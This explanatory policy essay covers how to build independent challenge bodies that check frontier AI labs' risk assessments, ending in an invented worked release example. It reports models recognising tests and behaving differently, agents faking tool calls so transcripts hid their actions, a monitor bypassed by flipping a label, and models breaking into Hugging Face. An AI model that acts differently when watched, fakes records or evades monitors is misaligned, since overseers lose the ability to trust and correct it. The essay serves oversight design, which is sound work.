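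A second measurement is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first. An office that runs its own tests on a model may make the same error as the lab, because models can often detect that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this could distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects signs of being checked, or badly because it treats a simulation as having no consequences.

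*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internal activity that suggested the model recognized it was being tested in about 26 percent of problems from a standard coding test and 16 percent of cases in a test for destructive behavior. The figure was under 1 percent in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *SayDo* (2026) examined models controlling robots in simulation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 percent of the other hazardous episodes. If the model never suspected a test in real use, the 39 percent figure would be the better guide to its behavior there. But it may have suspected a test mainly when the hazard was obvious, which would also have made the task easier to refuse.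 In one episode, the model suspected a test and considered refusing, but went ahead with the pour after guessing that the test "probably wants the pour done".

Experiments that change the model's awareness are more convincing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and direction of such effects vary between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior.

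Training can make the problem worse. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behavior but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from models recognizing that they were being tested.

If a lab and an outside office both find that a model misbehaves in 1 percent of tests, their agreement is weak evidence of how the model behaves outside tests, because it may act differently when it thinks it is unobserved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. Such a refusal is a useful result, and an office should record it as grounds for a wider range of uncertainty.

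An office with enough access can partly get around the problem of models recognizing tests. With access to the model's internals, it can suppress the signs that the model recognizes a test and run the test again. With records of real use, it can check whether the model misbehaves more often there than in tests. Outsiders who can only send questions to the finished model can't do either.

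## How should a challenge body for a frontier lab be built?

A good challenge body would know a lab's systems about as well as the staff do without depending on the lab's goodwill. No existing form of organization offers both that knowledge and that independence. The most promising design is probably a team of outside assessors who work inside the lab but whom someone else selects and pays. The lab would have to answer their objections in writing before a release, and the assessors could take the most serious disputes to the lab's board and then to a government body.

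### Four forms

An internal office that reports to the board is the easiest to set up. Its staff already have clearance, know whom to ask and can start while a model is still in training. But the directors answer to shareholders who gain from a release, so the office doesn't fully meet the definition of independent challenge. It is most likely to fail by depending for money on the programs it is meant to check, which weakened NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident. A budget that the board fixes for several years would help prevent this.

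Embedded assessors are outsiders with employee-like access, usually at the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a GovAI paper, recommends that labs start hosting them now. METR ran the first trial in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The monitor covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and an agent could remove the label by changing one setting. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found that the monitor missed subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours, one of the clearest cases of an outside finding changing a lab's safeguards.

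Embedded assessment has two weaknesses: the lab can end it, and assessors who share an office with the staff for years may come to think like them.

An industry standards body would examine many labs under common rules. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposes one in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would operate under federal oversight and be modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Labs would provide most of the funding, and independent experts and open-source developers would have seats on the board. At first, labs would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US.

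The labs' current plan is weaker. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with other labs (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Later that month, The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce the standards (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The labs first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea of a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have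 discussed creating their own standards body*).

If labs pay into a common fund, no examiner depends on a single client. But the member labs would also write the rules. This would be like Gujarat's plants jointly running the pool that paid their auditors. The labs' existing association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes outside assessment as something for firms to use "where appropriate". The new body may also leave out some of the developers that most need checking. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, and some in the industry fear that the standards could shut out competitors (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*).

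A government institute is the only one of the four that could compel a lab to cooperate, and it could also check the lab's claims against classified information. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models, though 李 reports that some members of the labs' working group doubt it has the resources for increasingly complex tests. An institute can also lose its staff suddenly, as the Pentagon's testing office did. And a government that wants its country's labs to beat foreign competitors has a reason to prefer reassuring answers. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated reactors.

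| | Internal office | Embedded assessors | Industry body | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to | The board | Their own organization | A board that members help choose | A minister or legislature |
| Who selects and pays | The lab | The lab, unless a third party does | The labs jointly | The government |
| Access | Nearly everything | What comparable employees see | Models and agreed documents | Whatever the law allows |
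| Estimate or review | Either | Either | Mostly standard tests | Either |
| Weight in the decision | Advice to the board | Advice, perhaps with escalation | Pass or fail, if members accept it | Can be binding |
| Publication | Unlikely | Reports with redactions | Test results | Subject to official secrecy |
| Later scoring | Outsiders must trust the lab | Possible at each lab | Easy to compare labs | Possible if the law requires data |
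| Likeliest failure | Executives control careers | Fear of losing access | Weak rules | Too few experts |

These forms can be combined. Embedded assessors could do the detailed examination, an industry fund could pay them, and a government institute could recheck a sample and hear disputes. Most of the design choices below assume an arrangement like this.

Charnock and colleagues pose seven questions about embedded assessments: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms they work, what they publish and how they escalate a concern. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, addresses some of the same issues through five conditions: independence, a range of expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. Two of the paper's authors signed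 the letter, so the two documents are not independent support for the same design. Several other signatories run organizations that could carry out these assessments.

### What should the assessors examine?

Charnock and colleagues want assessors to cover at least the monitoring of agents used inside the lab, the controls that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. All three depend on systems outsiders can't test remotely, and recent incidents exposed gaps in them.

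A fixed list makes the work manageable and lets readers compare one quarter with the next. But a lab can do well on the listed items while the danger is in something the list leaves out. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of internal agent traffic, but the unmonitored part included the cybersecurity tests during which its models broke into Hugging Face.

The Center for Democracy and Technology cites as a warning a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The group's *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that outsiders need to investigate without limits on what they examine or how they describe it. No lab will grant complete freedom, but a contract could list compulsory subjects and leave, say, a quarter of the assessors' time for whatever worries them.

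The three subjects also leave out the lab's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. They test safeguards, but a release depends on that judgment. The scope should therefore include the draft risk assessment and the evidence for each of its main claims.

### Access and security

Charnock and colleagues propose giving assessors the same access as employees who do similar work. Assessors could use the lab's systems, question its staff and read its documents. The lab would grant further requests unless it gave a specific reason to refuse.

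Reviewers need all three kinds of access because each can mislead on its own. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed contained techniques for faking tool calls, so the recorded commands no longer matched what the agents had done. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, which made such gaps harder to fill.

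Labs' main objection is that outsiders will learn valuable secrets. An assessor sitting in the office may overhear plans that have nothing to do with safety. But working on site can be safer than working remotely, because nobody has to send credentials for sensitive systems over the internet. The lab can supply the laptops, log what assessors open and stop them from taking copies away. A waiting period before assessors may join a competitor would also help. Some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. An assessor bound by similar terms could pose less risk than an engineer who is free to join a rival next month.

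Legal exposure is harder to manage. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A lab that expects a similar order may put less in writing, and its staff may move awkward discussions to channels the assessors can't see. Contracts can require assessors to warn the lab of a court demand and ask for confidential treatment, but can't rule out disclosure. A careful lab has to accept some of this risk, because an assessment is useful only if it can uncover embarrassing problems.

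### Who selects and pays them?

The AI Evaluator Forum would exclude evaluators that a lab owns or governs, that do other significant business with it, or whose payment depends on what they find. It also asks for funding that continues when the findings are unfavorable to the lab. The funding condition is the most demanding, and a lab that pays its assessors directly can hardly meet it.

Gujarat's experience supports paying assessors from a common pool and having a third party assign them. Labs could pay into the pool according to their revenue. An appointing panel could choose at random among the teams qualified for a given subject and assign them to labs for two or three years. A lab could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest or a security problem, but it could not remove a team because of its conclusions.

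The argument for letting the lab choose is that it knows which skills it needs and will speak more freely to people it trusts. If participation is voluntary, the lab may also refuse to take part unless it can choose. In that case, a long contract that the lab can't easily cancel would be a reasonable second best.

Whoever appoints the assessors should also have someone check them. The labs' planned standards body would certify auditors, but the companies under audit would run it, so it is an unsatisfying answer to Desai's question about who audits the auditors. A separate organization could instead repeat a tenth of the tests at each lab. Embedding more than one organization, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, would also show where assessors disagree.

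### Before a release or all the time?

A review just before release gives assessors the most influence, because the lab still wants to release the model, but it also gives them the least time. Hassabis's 30 days would have been enough for only one of METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which took between three and ten weeks. A review just before release would also come too late for dangers that begin when a lab first uses a model internally.

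Charnock and colleagues therefore favor a continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and federal bank examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Continuous access also avoids having to decide beforehand how long a job will take. The visit to OpenAI, for example, was supposed to last two days and took six.

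However, resident assessors cost more and may grow too close to the lab's staff. Rotating them helps, though each new assessor must learn the lab's systems. Colleagues based outside the lab can review the findings instead. Unannounced inspections, which nuclear and food inspectors use, would be hard to arrange at a lab, and they add little where assessors are already present every day.

Continuous access and a pre-release check work best together. Assessors who have followed a model since training can spend the last few weeks before release on what changed, instead of learning how the monitoring works.

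### Should they make their own estimate?

An independent estimate can reveal dangers that a review would miss, but estimating every risk in a long report from scratch would take too many people. Assessors could make their own estimates only for the few claims on which the release most depends.

The assessors should record their own figures before they see the lab's, so that the lab's figures don't influence theirs. They can then read the lab's draft and review the whole argument. The lab and its assessors could keep their meeting short by adapting the Pentagon's old rule of thumb, under which a gap of more than 10 percent led to a discussion. For probabilities, they could agree in advance to discuss any estimates that differ by a factor of three or more, and try to find the assumption that causes the difference.

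### When they disagree

#### Advice and written answers

If assessors can only advise, the lab has little to fear from talking to them, and its executives clearly remain responsible for the release. But the lab can also ignore their advice. Pentagon officials based only one procurement budget in 25 entirely on the independent estimate.

Requiring the lab to answer objections would add little further burden. Before approving a release, the responsible executive would have to state in writing which objections the lab accepts, which it rejects and why, and what it will do by when. Charnock and colleagues recommend that labs publish a similar response to their assessors' reports, followed by progress updates, but they don't tie it to a release date. Requiring the answer before release would be stricter, because the lab couldn't put off an awkward reply until the model was already in use.

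Executives could satisfy the rule by writing only that they took the concern seriously. To prevent this, the assessors could write the last entry in the record, marking each objection as resolved or unresolved. Even an evasive answer would leave a better record than the Pentagon's decision memoranda did.

#### Escalation

An objection also has to reach someone with the power to act on it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that findings go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and that serious or unresolved ones go to the board or another oversight body. But at Anthropic this officer is one of the two people who approve the risk assessment, so they would be judging an objection to their own decision. The assessors need to be able to report directly to the board from the start, and the AI Evaluator Forum asks for "prompt and unfiltered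 communication" with it.

The board is a better judge than the executives but has its own interest in the company's success. Charnock and colleagues therefore want particularly serious disputes to go to a government body as a last resort. They admit that this may be difficult while assessments remain voluntary, because the prospect of being reported to a regulator could deter labs from agreeing to them. They also leave open which disputes would be serious enough. A clear rule would be better than asking assessors to decide during a dispute. For instance, a dispute might go to the regulator automatically if the board approves a release while the assessors' estimate of the risk of a severe harm is still at least ten times the lab's.

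Individual assessors also need protection if they report a danger to the authorities against the wishes of the lab or their own employer. Without it, the two organizations could quietly agree to keep a problem from the board and the regulator.

#### A power to delay

None of the escalation options that Charnock and colleagues list allows assessors to delay a release themselves. The case for giving them this power is that some harms can't be undone, and a lab under pressure may release a model before answering an objection. NASA's experience with the shuttle boosters and the FAA's with the 737 MAX show that an alarming risk estimate alone may not stop an organization from going ahead.

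A full veto has serious drawbacks, though. It blurs responsibility, because letting a release through looks like approving it, and after an accident executives could point out that the assessors had passed the model. It also makes the assessors less independent of the judgment they check, because they would have a record of approvals to defend and so a reason to play down evidence that an earlier one was a mistake.

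Vetoes also cause delay, and assessors who are blamed for disasters but not for lost time will tend to use them too often. A delay can even increase risk if the new model has better safeguards than the one people are using in the meantime. Still, when the possible harm is very large, a short delay can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. Suppose holding a release for two weeks costs $100 million and the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion. The hold pays for itself if it lowers the chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points. But nobody can measure such a small reduction, so assessors could justify almost any hold this way.

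Competition may be the strongest objection. A lab that grants a veto can lose customers and staff to a rival that doesn't, and the rival may be less careful. The first lab would then have good reason to withdraw. A law that binds every lab in a country removes much of this problem, but it can't bind foreign developers that sell elsewhere.

These objections are much weaker against a short pause than against a veto. The assessors could ask the board's safety committee to pause a release for up to 14 days, once per model, with written reasons. Only a public authority could extend the pause. This would give the assessors time to be heard while leaving the decision with people who are accountable for it.

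The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept something stronger in principle. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that all three propose bodies that could limit access to systems they judge too dangerous, and Hassabis would let his proposed standards body coordinate a slowdown among labs if necessary. Axios also reports that fears about cyberattacks led US officials to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A law that specified who may delay a release, on what evidence and for how long would be easier for labs to plan around than improvised intervention.

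### What should the public see?

The least open option is for the lab to keep the assessment's existence secret. It could also announce the assessment without its findings, or allow a summary. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least quarterly, covering the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the lab has not yet carried out. Assessors would control the text, and the lab could remove only sensitive information.

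Secrecy has some advantages. Publishing a weakness in a monitoring system could help an attacker, and a lab that expects every finding to become public may give assessors less access. Some labs may want an exit clause that lets them withdraw and block the findings. Charnock and colleagues accept that such a clause could encourage participation, but it would remove bad results from the public record. The clause may be tolerable in a first trial but should not be part of a permanent arrangement.

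Neither document covers redaction well enough. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only for a limited time before publication and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. The terms for the OpenAI investigation were far broader and let the company redact almost any nonpublic information. But even the Forum's narrower list might have allowed most of Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment, since details that help rivals move faster are intellectual property. To make redactions less damaging, assessors should state whether the missing material changes their conclusions, and the board and a regulator should receive the full text.

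### Keeping score

The contract should name someone other than the lab or the assessors to keep the sealed estimates, the written answers and the later outcomes. An industry body would suit this role because it could compare labs that use similar safeguards. The record keeper should score objections as well as reassurances, because the board and the panel that appoints the assessors need to know if, say, nine in ten objections prove unfounded.

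### Are there enough people?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people qualified to challenge a frontier lab's risk assessment. Charnock and colleagues call the number of qualified organizations relatively small, citing *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The same few people are also mentioned repeatedly. For example, 李 reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was among those discussed as scientific advisers to the labs' standards body, though the working group had not yet formally approached some of the candidates on its list.

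As a rough estimate, challenge teams for five labs would need about 80 people. This assumes that each lab hosts three teams of four, one for agents and their safeguards, one for alignment, and one for biological and cyber misuse. Those teams take 60 people, and another 20 could cover rotation and recheck the work. If each person costs $500,000 a year with overheads, the total is $40 million, or $8 million per lab. That would be 1.6 percent of revenue for a company that only just meets California's $500 million revenue threshold, and the largest labs earn many times more.

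Computing is another expense. The investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine, far too many to read, so they had to leave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. This AI-assisted analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. Even so, labs can afford the money far more easily than evaluators can find the people. METR's assessment of a single question, research speed at Anthropic, took about 27 person-weeks, so repeating it every quarter at five labs would occupy about 11 people full-time.

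Reviewers of frontier models also have little time. Norway's consultants spend two to five months reviewing a project that may take years to build, so a careful review adds only a small fraction to the schedule. A frontier model may have a successor within a few months. Anthropic had a more capable model before METR finished its May review of Opus 4.6. A new team that needed three months for each release would always be assessing the previous model. Resident assessors can learn most of what they need before a release, which is another reason to prefer them despite their cost.

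A challenge body with too few people would do better to cover fewer questions properly than to sign off on all of them. An assessor should be able to report that a claim remains unchecked, and the lab should have to treat that claim as uncertain.

### One release decision, worked through

The lab, model and figures in the following example are invented. The lab plans to release the model on June 1, 2027, and a team of outside assessors has worked there since January. The draft risk assessment depends on a claim that the lab's monitor misses at most 2 percent of harmful actions by AI agents. The lab and the team have agreed to discuss any estimates that differ by a factor of three.

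| Date (2027) | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| April 26 | Head of risk assessment | Gives the assessors the model and the list of main claims, but not the lab's figures |
| May 7 | Lead assessor | Deposits an estimate with the record keeper: the monitor misses 8 percent |
| May 10 | Head of risk assessment | Hands over the draft, which gives 2 percent and rates the risk "very low" |
| May 14 | Lead assessor | Files a written objection and recommends keeping subagents switched off until the lab fixes the monitor |
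| May 19 | Chief safety officer | Agrees to fix the monitor but refuses to switch off subagents |
| May 20 | Lead assessor | Marks the objection as unresolved and takes it to the board's safety committee |
| May 27 | Chair of the safety committee | Hears both sides and postpones the release by a week |
| June 4 | Chief executive | Signs the written response and approves the release |
| June 8 | The lab | Releases the model |
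| June 22 | Lead assessor | Publishes the report, the lab's answer and the remaining disagreement |

The lab's test left out subagents, which account for about 30 percent of real use. The lab planted 500 harmful actions, none of them from subagents, and its monitor missed 10. The assessors planted 200, including 60 from subagents to match real use. The monitor missed 14 of those 60 and 2 of the other 140. The two tests therefore agreed fairly well on ordinary agents, and almost the whole gap between their overall miss rates came from subagents.

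By May 27 the lab had fixed part of the problem. In a new test, the monitor missed 15 of 300 actions by subagents, or 5 percent. If subagents remain at 30 percent of use, the overall miss rate is about 2.5 percent, much better than 8 percent but still above the lab's claim. The committee used the extra week to have engineers block subagents from the most sensitive systems.

In the response, the chief executive accepts the objection to the test and agrees to repair the monitor, but rejects a complete ban on subagents because customers rely on them and the new block covers the most dangerous uses. The chief executive also raises the risk rating from "very low" to "low" and predicts that the monitor will miss 2 percent of harmful actions in a fresh test in September. The lead assessor predicts 4 percent, expecting agents to find tricks that neither side has tried, and records that the disagreement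 remains.

On September 7, a different evaluation organization plants 1,000 actions, and the monitor misses 35, or 3.5%. The record keeper notes that the assessors' estimate was half a percentage point too high and the lab's was one and a half points too low.
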